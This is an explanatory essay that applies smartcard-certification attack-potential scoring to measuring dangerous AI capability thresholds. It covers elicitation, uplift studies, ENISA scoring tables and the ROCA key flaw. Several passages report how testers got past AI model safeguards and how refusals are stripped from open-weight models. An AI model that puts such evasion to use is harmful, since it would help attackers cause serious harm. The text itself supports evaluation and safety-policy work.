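# Defining dangerous AI capability thresholds by attacker effort: lessons from security certification

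## Why AI capability thresholds go out of date

An AI capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI model requires specified safeguards or restrictions. Developers of the most advanced models publish such thresholds in their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that these companies committed to doing so around the Seoul AI summit of 2024, and that newer laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require it.

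A company writes a threshold on one date and tests a model against it on another. After release, the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour) do not change, but people keep learning how to get more out of the model. A model that fell well short of a threshold at launch may therefore cross it a year later.

Security evaluators have faced a similar problem for decades. They rate products such as smartcards and safes by what an attacker would need to defeat them, and they have had to revise the ratings as attackers' tools improved. An AI threshold can also be based on attacker effort, which is the time, skill, knowledge, access, equipment and money an attacker needs to cause a given harm. An effort-based threshold is the least effort an attacker needs to cause a specified harm with a model's help.

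### Thresholds, elicitation, safeguards and uplift

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example of a typical capability threshold in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). A model reaches this threshold if it can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The brief compares capability thresholds with thresholds based on training compute and on estimated risk. Regulators can easily measure the computing power used to train a model, but it is a poor guide to danger because some small models are capable and some large ones are harmless. Estimated risk, such as the probability of mass deaths, is much closer to what matters, but nobody can yet estimate it well. Most developers have settled on capabilities as a compromise. Depending on the policy, reaching a capability threshold triggers either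 a prescribed set of safeguards or a further assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

To find out whether a model has a capability, testers have to draw it out. This is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, agent software (a "scaffold" that lets the model act in many steps), fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) or more computing at run time. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, gives an example in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model. They did not change the model itself, but its success rate on their hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

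Safeguards are measures a developer adds to stop people misusing a model. If a user asks for help growing a dangerous virus, training may lead the model to refuse, or a separate program may screen the request and block the answer. A jailbreak is a way to get past safeguards.

Uplift is how much further, faster or more cheaply an attacker gets with the model than without it. The baseline is what that attacker could already do without the model at a given date. The institute asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible version were 4.7 times as high for those with access to frontier models as for the baseline group, which had only the internet.

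The size of an uplift depends heavily on which step in the path to harm is measured. In the eight-week trial behind *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five hands-on tasks, some with only the internet and some with then-current AI models as well. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts a large effect on written instructions with no significant effect on completing several stages of the laboratory work. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the harm and the attacker are specified.

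### What moves while the model stays the same

Of the changes that make a threshold go out of date, a change in the model's score is the easiest to see. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training and converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced it. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, while fine-tuning typically cost under one percent as much as the original training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes a published score as a combination of the model's ability and the quality of the scaffold around it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim describes only one test configuration if it leaves out how the capability was elicited.

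Developers know this, and one company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But nobody has a good unit for measuring the drift. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to these policies, reproduces a clause under which six months' worth of accumulated elicitation gains triggered a new assessment, a threshold the company set in calendar time because it had no better metric.

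The baseline also moves as developers release other models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without permission. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker without access to the newest closed model can therefore expect an open-weight model with comparable hacking ability within about half a year, and no one can withdraw the weights once they are released.

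Baselines also differ between attackers at any given time. CSIS describes each actor as having partly built a ladder from expertise, money, materials and staff, with the model supplying some of the missing rungs. A state laboratory and a lone novice may gain quite different amounts from the same model. The same harm can also take more effort from one year to the next if software vendors fix flaws or DNA suppliers start screening orders.

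The price of the effort itself also falls. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 47 percent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, a user paid roughly 30 cents a question to get 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than eighteen months later, the price was 0.04 cents.

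That rate does not apply directly to an unchanged model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly prices for models in a large online marketplace. Quality-adjusted prices fell about 70 percent a year, a slower rate than Roodman and Bye found for a differently defined quantity. The fall came from new models entering the market. Sellers seldom changed the list prices of existing models, and for heavily used ones, increases were as common as cuts. An attacker who depends on one closed model will therefore see little change in its price per token, the unit of text by which providers bill.

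The rest of the attack does get cheaper. Newer models can take over the routine steps, and better scaffolds waste fewer tokens. The AI Security Institute's improved scaffold reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens the older one needed. Measured ability also tends to rise with the amount a tester spends, so a saving of that size matters even when the posted price stays the same.

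### Getting full performance and getting past safeguards

"Effort" covers both elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance on a task, and evading its safeguards. People often confuse the two because the same technique can serve both. Fine-tuning, for example, may improve a skill or remove refusals. Similarly, a failed test may mean that the model lacked the ability to do the task or that it had the ability but did not use it.

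Testers separate them by using a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends such versions partly because even attackers with few resources can now get round ordinary refusals. Elicitation still takes effort once the safeguards are removed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Yet the models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices did not get the models' best performance despite having ample time, up to thirteen hours on the longest tasks.

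*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to measure the effort of causing harm with a model separately from the effort of getting past its safeguards. A hypothetical developer first estimates how long a novice would need to cause large-scale harm with a model that answers every request. A red team, testers whom the developer pays to attack its defences, then records how long it takes to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The developer adds this time to the first estimate to work out how many attackers the extra effort would deter.

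Elicitation tends to get easier over time, because techniques spread and nobody can recall them. Evasion sometimes gets harder, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can repair the safeguards. The AI Security Institute's experts needed ten minutes to get round the safeguards against biological misuse in one system, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The comparison shows that strong defences are possible, but it is weak evidence about the typical model. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while testers got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Users of open-weight models can remove refusals with little effort, and the developer cannot repair copies they have already downloaded.

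A capability threshold is meant to determine whether a model needs safeguards, so it makes sense to measure the model without them. In the notation below, "effort with the model" means the effort an attacker needs when using the model with its refusals removed.

### Three forms of threshold

Let S(t) be a model's score on a chosen test with the best elicitation available at date t. Let E(t) be the least effort a specified attacker needs at date t to cause a specified harm using the model, and let E0(t) be the least effort the attacker needs without it. The cut-offs s, E* and k are chosen in advance.

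| Form of threshold | The model crosses it when | What drifts with time |
|---|---|---|
| Score-based | S(t) ≥ s | S(t), as elicitation improves and, if the test has a fixed money budget, as computing gets cheaper |
| Absolute effort | E(t) < E* | E(t), with elicitation, prices, the attacker's other tools and society's defences |
| Relative effort | E0(t)/E(t) > k | Both E(t) and E0(t), often at different speeds |

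A score-based threshold is the simplest kind to test. Its cut-off stays fixed, but the danger that a given score represents can change, because the test doesn't measure what attackers have besides the model.

An absolute threshold is tied more closely to the harm. If E* is 100 hours of a novice's work, whether it is crossed depends on how long a novice needs to cause the harm with any mix of tools. The unit matters because a fixed sum of dollars buys more machine work each year, while a threshold in hours misses an attacker who pays for computing instead of working longer.

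An attacker who has the model can choose not to use it, so the effort needed with the model, E(t), can never exceed the effort needed without it, E0(t). With this form of threshold, once other tools bring E0(t) below E*, every model crosses it, even one that doesn't help the attacker.

A relative threshold avoids that result by counting only what the model adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Companies differ on whether their thresholds make this comparison. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks as having a stated comparison case, "without generative AI", and OpenAI's thresholds as having none.

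A model can move closer to the absolute effort threshold while moving further from the relative one. In a hypothetical example, the harm takes 1,000 hours to cause without a model and 250 hours with it, the absolute threshold is E* = 100 hours, and the relative threshold is k = 5. The ratio is 4, so the model crosses neither threshold. A year later, the harm takes 300 hours without the model and 90 hours with it. The model now crosses the absolute threshold, but the ratio has fallen to 3.3, further from the relative threshold, even though the harm has become much easier to cause.

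Whether a new model crosses a threshold can depend on what the baseline includes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of a "slippery slope" in which total risk could keep growing if each new model is compared only with existing ones. Fixing the baseline at a world without AI prevents that, but it also counts abilities that everyone already has against the new model.

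To express E(t) as a single number, an evaluator also has to choose a probability of success. Clymer and colleagues use a curve that relates the time a novice spends on an attempt to the chance of success. A 10 percent chance will usually take far less time than a 50 percent chance. They combine the curve with an estimate of how long would-be attackers are willing to persist. Evaluators can also use that estimate as a principled way to set E*, since requiring more effort protects people only to the extent that it deters or defeats attackers.

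### What certification does, and how the direction reverses

A certification scheme divides the evaluation of a product among separate parties. Under Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating product security, the developer engages an accredited laboratory and gives it the product and supporting evidence. The developer usually also pays, according to *Terms and Definitions*, a glossary from the certifying body TrustCB. The laboratory evaluates the product and reports its results, and the CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?* notes that the developer may deal with problems as the laboratory finds them. The certifying body oversees the laboratory and issues the certificate. Countries in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement accept one another's certificates. In the EU's scheme, certifying bodies and laboratories need accreditation and, for products at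 the "high" assurance level, a further authorisation, according to the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA. AI developers, by contrast, often rely on internal proprietary tests, and Anterola and colleagues say this makes it difficult for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The larger difference is that a smartcard is the attacker's target, while an AI model is the attacker's tool. Smartcard evaluators check whether breaking the card takes enough effort, and that effort rises as cards improve. Evaluators of an AI model check whether causing harm with it takes too little effort, and a more capable model reduces the effort needed. When they test the model's safeguards, however, more effort counts in the developer's favour, as in smartcard certification, because the safeguards are what the attacker is trying to defeat.

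Evaluators can overestimate the effort an attack requires, which makes both smartcards and AI models look safer than they are. They report the successful method that takes the least effort of those they tried, but an easier one may exist. As a result, a smartcard may receive a certificate it does not deserve, or an AI model may cross a threshold unnoticed, so that safeguards are not deployed. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a capability assessment as valid only for a limited time.

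## How smartcard evaluators score attacks and revise the scores as tools improve

A smartcard, such as a bank card, contains a chip that stores secret keys. Anyone who has the card can attack it in private for as long as they like. Evaluators express the effort needed to break a card as a points score called attack potential. A higher score means a harder attack.

The EU's current scoring rules are in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). They draw on the work of JHAS, an expert group of chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certifying bodies. Earlier editions go back to at least 2002. The group has changed few of the point values but much of what the categories contain.

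### Scoring each attack twice

Evaluators score an attack in two phases and add the scores. In the first phase, identification, an attacker works out the attack and shows that it succeeds on the product. This phase includes the time spent building equipment and ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. In the second phase, exploitation, a different attacker follows the script to repeat the attack on another card.

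Suppose an attacker fires a laser at a chip to make it skip a security check. During identification, the attacker searches for the right spot on the chip and the right moment to fire. The script records both, so the second attacker doesn't have to search. ENISA assumes that other attackers get the whole script, and calls this a worst case because rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

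The general Common Criteria method has no such split. Smartcard evaluators keep it because the risk to a card issuer changes once somebody publishes a script online. They often estimate the exploitation score without carrying out the full second phase. If the first attack reveals a master key shared by all the cards, exploitation gets no points, since the script already contains the key.

### The six factors

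These are the points in the current edition, with the hardest category of each factor first. A star means "not practical", and an attack with any star gets a high rating whatever its other points.

| Factor | Category | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Not practical | * | * |
| | Over four months (by exception) | 6 | 10 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
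| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Not practical | * | * |
| | Critical+ | 9 | * |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Access to samples | Not practical | * | * |
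| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Specialized | 3 | 4 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | None | 0 | 0 |
| Open samples | Critical | 9 | n/a |
| | Sensitive | 5 | n/a |
| | Restricted | 2 | n/a |
| | Public or not required | 0 | n/a |

**Time** means the time an attacker would need, which may differ from the time the evaluator spent. An attack gets 5 points if it takes over a month to work out and 8 if it takes over a month to repeat. The threshold for "not practical" depends on how people use the card. An attack that takes a week is useless if the bank cancels lost cards within days, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds a key for the whole system. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general figure, which is about how long issuers use a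 generation of cards before replacing it.

**Expertise** depends on whether the attacker has to adapt anything. Proficient attackers follow existing procedures and adjust settings as a manual describes. Experts can devise new attacks, implement one from a newly published paper, or redesign a known one to get past a particular defence. Being able to run a very complex instrument can also qualify an attacker as an expert. The "multiple expert" level requires expertise in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. Because laboratories develop their own procedures over the years, ENISA tells them to rate an attack by how difficult it would be for outsiders without those procedures.

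Evaluators score **knowledge of the product** by how closely the developer guards the information an attacker needs. The developer shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement and keeps critical information within teams that strictly need it. Only a few individuals know critical+ information.

**Access to samples** counts the cards an attacker uses up, because some attacks destroy cards and others succeed only occasionally. An attack is not practical if it uses more cards than a set limit. For a product made in n copies, the limit for identification is the lower of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log n)²), rounded down. The limit for exploitation is the lower of 500 and n/(1 + (log n)³). With 20,000 copies, the limits are 1,025 and 248 cards.

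A developer can also claim the chip's packaging as part of its protection, which can add up to 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation. In three examples invented by ENISA, the same laser attack scores 18 on a bare chip, 21 if the package is risky to open, and 24 if opening it takes several experts and rare tools.

Evaluators rate **equipment** mainly by the purchase price of each instrument. Instruments up to €10,000 are standard, those from €10,000 to €200,000 are specialized, and more expensive ones are bespoke. When an attack needs several kinds of equipment, evaluators normally score only the highest category, but if it needs clearly different specialized test benches, these together count as bespoke.

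**Open samples** are test copies with some protections removed, and they have a scoring rule of their own.

### From points to a rating

| Total | The product resists attackers with an attack potential of |
|---|---|
| 31 and above | High |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 0–15 | No rating |

Certification schemes base their requirements on these bands. The draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), for example, covers smartcard platforms at two levels of vulnerability testing, one tied to moderate attack potential and the other to high. To pass at the high level, a product must withstand every attack that scores less than 31.

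*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) describes an attack that extracts a key for the widely used cipher AES from a secure chip. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes. The attacker records the consumption over many encryptions, guesses a small part of the key, and predicts how the consumption would have varied if the guess were right. The guess whose prediction best fits the recordings is probably correct, and the attacker moves on to the next part.

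| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The total is 26, which is in the moderate band. In Thiebeauld's example the customer requires 31, so the chip falls short.

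Much of the score in this example depends on things outside the chip. If the measuring equipment became cheap enough to count as standard, it would score 1 + 2 points instead of 3 + 4, and the total would fall from 26 to 22, one band lower. If the developer's confidential design became public, the 6 points for knowledge would be lost and the total would fall to 20, which is only basic. Both changes together would bring it to 16, one point above no rating. If the extracted key were a master key shared by every card, only the 17 identification points of the original 26 would remain.

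### The same chip in 2013 and 2025

Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) has the same five bands as the current edition, and the same points for expertise, equipment and numbers of samples. The main differences are these:

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Focused ion beams and scanning electron microscopes | All bespoke | Low-end specialized, high-end bespoke |
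| Computers linked over the internet | Bespoke | Specialized (hundreds of PCs) |
| Price limits for equipment | None | €10,000 and €200,000 |
| Rented equipment | Same rating as bought | May lose its bespoke rating |
| Longest time category | Over a month: 5 + 8 | Over four months: 6 + 10, by exception |
| Open samples, sensitive and critical | 4 and 6 | 5 and 9 |
| Hard-to-remove packaging | No extra points | Up to 2 + 4 |

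A focused ion beam can cut the wires inside a chip and lay down new ones, and a scanning electron microscope shows details too small for an optical microscope. In 2013, an attack that needed either tool scored 5 + 6 points for equipment. Today the same attack scores 3 + 4 if a low-end model is good enough.

In a hypothetical attack with a focused ion beam, an expert needs over a month and some sensitive design information to work out the attack, and another expert needs under a week to repeat it. Under the 2013 rules, the points for working it out and repeating it are 5 + 4 for time, 5 + 4 for expertise, 4 + 0 for knowledge, and 5 + 6 for a bespoke instrument. The total is 33, so the chip's resistance to this attack is high. Under the current rules, the same attack on the same chip scores 29 if a low-end instrument can do the job, so the resistance is moderate.

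The score could fall further in practice. ENISA expects equipment and expertise ratings to roughly match, since few people can run a bespoke instrument. If the cheaper machine is also easy enough to use that a proficient attacker can repeat the attack, the exploitation score drops by another 2 points.

Some of the revisions raise scores. Points for packaging give the same laser attack a higher score than it would have received in 2013, and the extra time category can also raise it. The comparison therefore does not show a steady decline in ratings, and a score has a definite meaning only together with the edition used to calculate it.

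### Keeping the categories current

In 2013 the experts sorted tools into categories one by one, with no stated price limits. Price bands let evaluators reclassify many tools as prices change, without waiting for a new edition. For example, they can treat an instrument as specialized when its market price, new or refurbished, falls from €210,000 to €190,000. Price is the main guide but not the only one, because some cheap tools are hard to obtain and some expensive ones can be rented. ENISA also expects to revise the bands as the market changes.

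Knowledge of attacks spreads too. The first team to invent a new kind of attack may spend months developing it, but evaluators count that effort only until a cut-off date, which the certifying body sets and the EU scheme then harmonises between countries. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), from which the EU adapted its document, calls an attack past this date "mature". Evaluators then count only the effort of applying the attack to the product they are evaluating.

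Suppose an expert needs over a month to invent an attack, which earns 5 points for time and 5 for expertise. Once the attack is mature, a proficient attacker with the published procedure might apply it to a similar chip in under a week, which earns 2 points for each factor. The identification score for these two factors would then fall from 10 to 4. The drop happens all at once, on a date a committee has picked, even though knowledge of the attack will have spread gradually.

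The third device is a catalogue of attacks, including physical tampering, induced faults, measurements of power and radiation, weak random numbers and software flaws. A laboratory has to consider every entry, agree with the certifying body on which ones apply to the product, and add its own tests. Slides from CARDIS (2012), a smartcard research conference, describe such catalogues as a way to make evaluations more consistent. Schemes also recheck laboratories' competence over time to keep them at or close to the state of the art.

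The public catalogue only outlines the attacks. Certifying bodies hold the detailed descriptions and the reference examples of scores. Eurosmart (2026), the industry's European association, argues that this material must stay protected because it contains attack methods. This secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how current the detailed catalogue is. The public text has sometimes been old. The 2013 edition, for example, dated its collection of attacks to the last quarter of 2005.

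New editions also take time to gain legal force. The Joint Interpretation Library issued its text in February 2024, and the EU version followed a year later. A group of national authorities endorsed the EU version in March 2025, and ENISA lists the final document under 16 December 2025. It became applicable through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which entered into force on 29 December, nearly two years after the Joint Interpretation Library issued its text. The new edition applies to certifications that start after that date, and those already under way may continue with the old one. Certificates already issued follow separate rules. Eurosmart supports a proposal to publish such specifications on ENISA's website instead of adopting them by regulation, and expects this to make updates faster.

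### Attacks that need a special sample

Finding a chip's weak spot with a laser can take many attempts, because the evaluator has to vary the beam's width, energy, position and timing. A well-designed card may also disable itself when it detects an attack. Developers can shorten the search by supplying open samples, which let the evaluator run test software without the usual countermeasures. The evaluator can find the weak spots on these samples and then attack the real product. A related kind of sample has normal protections but a key the evaluator knows, which makes it easy to tell whether an attack is recovering the right key.

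Real attackers might not have such samples, although they could steal one or bribe an employee. The evaluator therefore calculates two scores. The first is an estimate of the effort the attack would take without the sample. The second is based on the effort the evaluator actually spent, as if the attack had been completed, plus points for how hard the sample is to obtain. The final score is normally the lower of the two. Merle's presentation on behalf of the expert group, *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, notes that the sample mainly affects the time factor.

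Here is a hypothetical laser attack scored both ways. Exploitation earns 10 points in either case, because the rules forbid open samples in that phase.

| Identification | Without the sample | With the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a month: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Cards used | Under 100: 2 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 3 |
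| Open sample | Not used: 0 | Sensitive: 5 |
| Total with exploitation | 25 | 26 |

The lower result is 25, so the rating is moderate. ENISA expects the two scores to be close and requires further analysis when they are not. If the developer had given these samples to any customer who signed a non-disclosure agreement, they would be classed as "restricted" and earn 2 points instead of 5. The second score would drop to 23, and the product would be rated enhanced-basic. Developers therefore have a reason to keep track of their test copies, though giving them to authorised laboratories does not lower the product's score.

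The rule of taking the lower score has an exception. If the attack is not practical without the sample, the evaluator discards the score calculated with the sample, and the product gets a high rating against that attack. In 2013 this was the only condition. The current edition also requires that the sample not be publicly available and that the developer formally declare that users cannot reach the sample's special function on ordinary products. If the developer later changes that declaration, the product needs a new assessment.

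The exception prevents a product from failing because of an attack that only an evaluator could carry out. It also relies heavily on the judgement that attackers could not carry out the attack without the sample. AI developers make a similar judgement when they test helpful-only models.

Machine-learning attacks depend on the same rule. In the AES attack above, the attacker relied on a general assumption about how power consumption reflects data. An attacker using machine learning instead takes a copy of the chip whose key is known, records its signals, and trains a neural network to recognise how the signals vary with the key. The network can then help recover an unknown key from another chip. Such attacks can defeat countermeasures that withstand ordinary power analysis. Against ciphers such as RSA, an attacker with a trained network may need only one recording from the target chip, so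 nearly all the effort goes into identification.

The 2013 edition's chapter on these attacks does not mention machine learning. The current edition requires the two-score procedure whenever only an open sample can supply the known keys for training. An attacker might instead train on what ENISA calls a "sibling product", one already on sale that resembles the chip but has fewer countermeasures or more functions. If anyone can buy a suitable sibling, the open sample adds no points, or 2 points if the sibling's suitability is not publicly known. A chip's rating can therefore fall because its maker sells a similar but less protected product.

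### Is it arbitrary to add the points?

The categories are only ranks. An expert knows more than a proficient attacker, but the 3-point difference between them doesn't correspond to any natural unit. Adding the points sets an exchange rate between unlike things. In the identification phase, an expert scores the same as more than a month of work, or an instrument costing over €200,000.

The smartcard scoring table gives expertise more weight relative to time than the general Common Criteria table does. O'Donoghue (2026) compares the two in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. The general table gives up to 19 points for time and 8 for expertise, while the smartcard table gives up to 16 for time and 13 for expertise across both phases.

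Adding the points is also odd. The time categories grow by multiples, from an hour to a day to a week. If the other factors followed the same pattern, adding points would amount to multiplying efforts. But when an attacker buys a microscope and then works with it for a month, the two efforts add rather than multiply.

Small differences at the edge of a category can also change an attack's rating. An instrument priced at €205,000 adds four more points over the two phases than one priced at €195,000, and the moderate band is only six points wide.

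According to Merle, the table developed over years of use, and the expert group checked it by scoring well-known attacks, which then became reference points for scoring new ones. The scheme's defenders do not claim to have derived the numbers from theory. The laboratory justifies every value in its report, the developer can challenge it, and the certifying body settles any disagreement. Thiebeauld credits the method with letting experts speak "(almost) the same language".

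This approach helps different laboratories score the same attack consistently, at least in a small field where the same people keep discussing the same kinds of chip. It does less to ensure that the scores measure real effort. Evaluators can use landmarks to rank a laser attack above or below a power-analysis attack, but not to establish that attackers give up at 31 points. The negotiation may also bias the result upwards, because the developer has a reason to argue for a higher score and no attacker takes part to argue for a lower one. It seems best to read the total as a rough ranking, in which a gap of two or three points means little unless it crosses a threshold that people have agreed to enforce.

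### Three months of testing

Evaluators have much less time than a patient attacker. ENISA estimates that testing takes about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. It acknowledges that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, whereas criminals could spend a year on a card that holds a valuable system-wide key.

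Evaluators estimate the attacker's time instead of reporting their own. An early version of the table had a row for attacks lasting one to three months, and Merle explains that the group removed the three-month limit to make this distinction clear. An evaluator who has recovered part of a key can stop and calculate how long the rest would take. With an open sample, the evaluator can switch off a countermeasure, measure how much information leaks, and estimate how many recordings an attacker would need with the countermeasure on.

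The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) already had a row for attacks that take more than four months. These attacks score 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation, compared with 5 and 8 for attacks that take "over a month". The 3 extra points can raise an attack's total from 28 to 31, which moves it from moderate to high. Evaluators may therefore use the row only if they calculate the attack time from measurements that show how it grows; intuition or a lucky success is not enough. If the developer disputes a well-founded estimate, the laboratory has to do extra tests without cutting back on the others it had planned.

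Extrapolation works for an attack that the evaluator has already found, but it gives no information about a different attack that somebody might discover in the sixth month. Open samples speed up the search, and the catalogue passes on what other laboratories have learned. Both make a missed attack less likely, but they can't rule one out. A high rating means that competent people, working for a few months with the methods known at the time, found no attack below 31 points.

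### Scoring attacks on software

The smartcard table suits physical attacks on a device that its owner seldom updates. Other industries have borrowed it because few accepted alternatives exist. The FIDO Alliance sets standards for logging in, and its *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) adapts attack potential to a software product protected by software tools. GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices, uses the smartcard method for phones and other connected hardware, and its attack experts are now working on a replacement method for scoring software attacks.

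O'Donoghue, who chairs the expert group, explains why the old table fits phones and other connected devices badly. Many smartcards share keys, so losing one key can compromise a whole class of products. A phone usually has its own keys, so breaking one does limited damage unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on others. Attackers mostly reach connected devices remotely, so the number of samples destroyed and the difficulty of opening a package are irrelevant. Manufacturers can also patch these devices regularly.

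Attacks with several stages cause a further problem. O'Donoghue gives the example of a published attack on the protected area of a phone's processor, where the phone runs its most sensitive operations apart from ordinary apps. The attacker had to find and combine four vulnerabilities, each worth 6 to 8 identification points, for a total of 24 to 32 before any points for exploitation.

The smartcard rules, however, require a single score for the whole attack. If one expert took over a month to build the chain with an ordinary computer, identification would score 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. If a layman could run the finished program in under an hour on standard equipment, exploitation would add 2. The total would be 13, too low for any rating, although O'Donoghue describes successful remote attacks of this kind as rare. Adding up scores for each stage of the chain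 may exaggerate the effort, because skills and tools carry over from one stage to the next, but the single score does not reflect how many separate flaws the attacker needed.

As of May 2026, the group proposes to describe three levels of resistance by the work an attacker does. At the low level, attackers with limited time and little knowledge of the target use public tools to find obvious flaws. At the medium level, attackers have significant expertise and adapt their own tools. At the advanced level, attackers with high expertise and plenty of time look for flaws that only a deep understanding of the software would reveal. The group also wants to separate general skill in software analysis from experience with the particular type of product. It is still considering whether a rating should include conditions such as needing the victim to open a file. GlobalPlatform (2026) plans to use the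 group's results in all the certification profiles of SESIP, its evaluation scheme for connected devices.

O'Donoghue's list of factors also includes "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, as a new topic under time, but the presentation assigns it no points. In the smartcard table, it could affect both time and expertise. If an AI agent allowed a layman to find the four-part chain in under a day, the identification score would fall from 11 points to 2. The proposed levels would also need revising, since they separate attackers by expertise and time.

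## Certified chips that were broken and certificates that expire

When someone breaks a certified product, its rating may be out of date because attackers' tools have improved since the evaluation. The rating may also have been wrong from the start, because the scale measured effort poorly or the evaluators missed an attack that was already possible. An expiry date is a sensible way to deal with improving tools, but it helps much less with a missed attack, since the next evaluators may miss it too.

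Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips, has had two well-documented failures, known as ROCA and EUCLEAK. Outside researchers found both.

### ROCA: weak keys from a certified library

To make an RSA key, a device picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone who can recover the primes from the product can forge the owner's signatures and read messages meant for the owner. If the primes are random and large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover them.

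Infineon's software library built its primes from a formula, probably to save time on a slow chip. The formula allowed far too few possible primes. In a 512-bit key, each prime had 99 bits of randomness instead of about 256. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the pattern from keys exported from cards, without seeing any of the library's code. They then adapted a known mathematical method to recover the primes from the public key alone, without access to the card. A test that takes microseconds on a laptop shows whether a key came from the library.

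Devices containing the library held certificates under Common Criteria, at EAL 5+, and under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and describe how thorough an evaluation is, and the plus sign marks extra requirements. The flawed code dates from 2012 or earlier, and the researchers told Infineon about it in February 2017, so it went unnoticed for about five years or more.

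Nemec and colleagues estimated the worst-case cost of breaking one key on computers rented from Amazon. The average cost would be half that.

| Key length | Time on one rented machine | Rental cost | Electricity alone, on the attacker's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 38 minutes | $0.06 | $0.002 |
| 1024 bits | 32 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2048 bits | 46 years | $40,305 | $944 |

The work divides easily between machines, so a thousand of them would need about 17 days for a 2048-bit key. The researchers generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, picked the 24 that needed the fewest attempts, broke each within a week and extrapolated from the timings. They did not break a randomly chosen 2048-bit key. An effort stated in dollars also depends on the attacker. By their figures, someone who already owns the computers and spreads their cost over many keys pays about a fortieth of the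 rental price.

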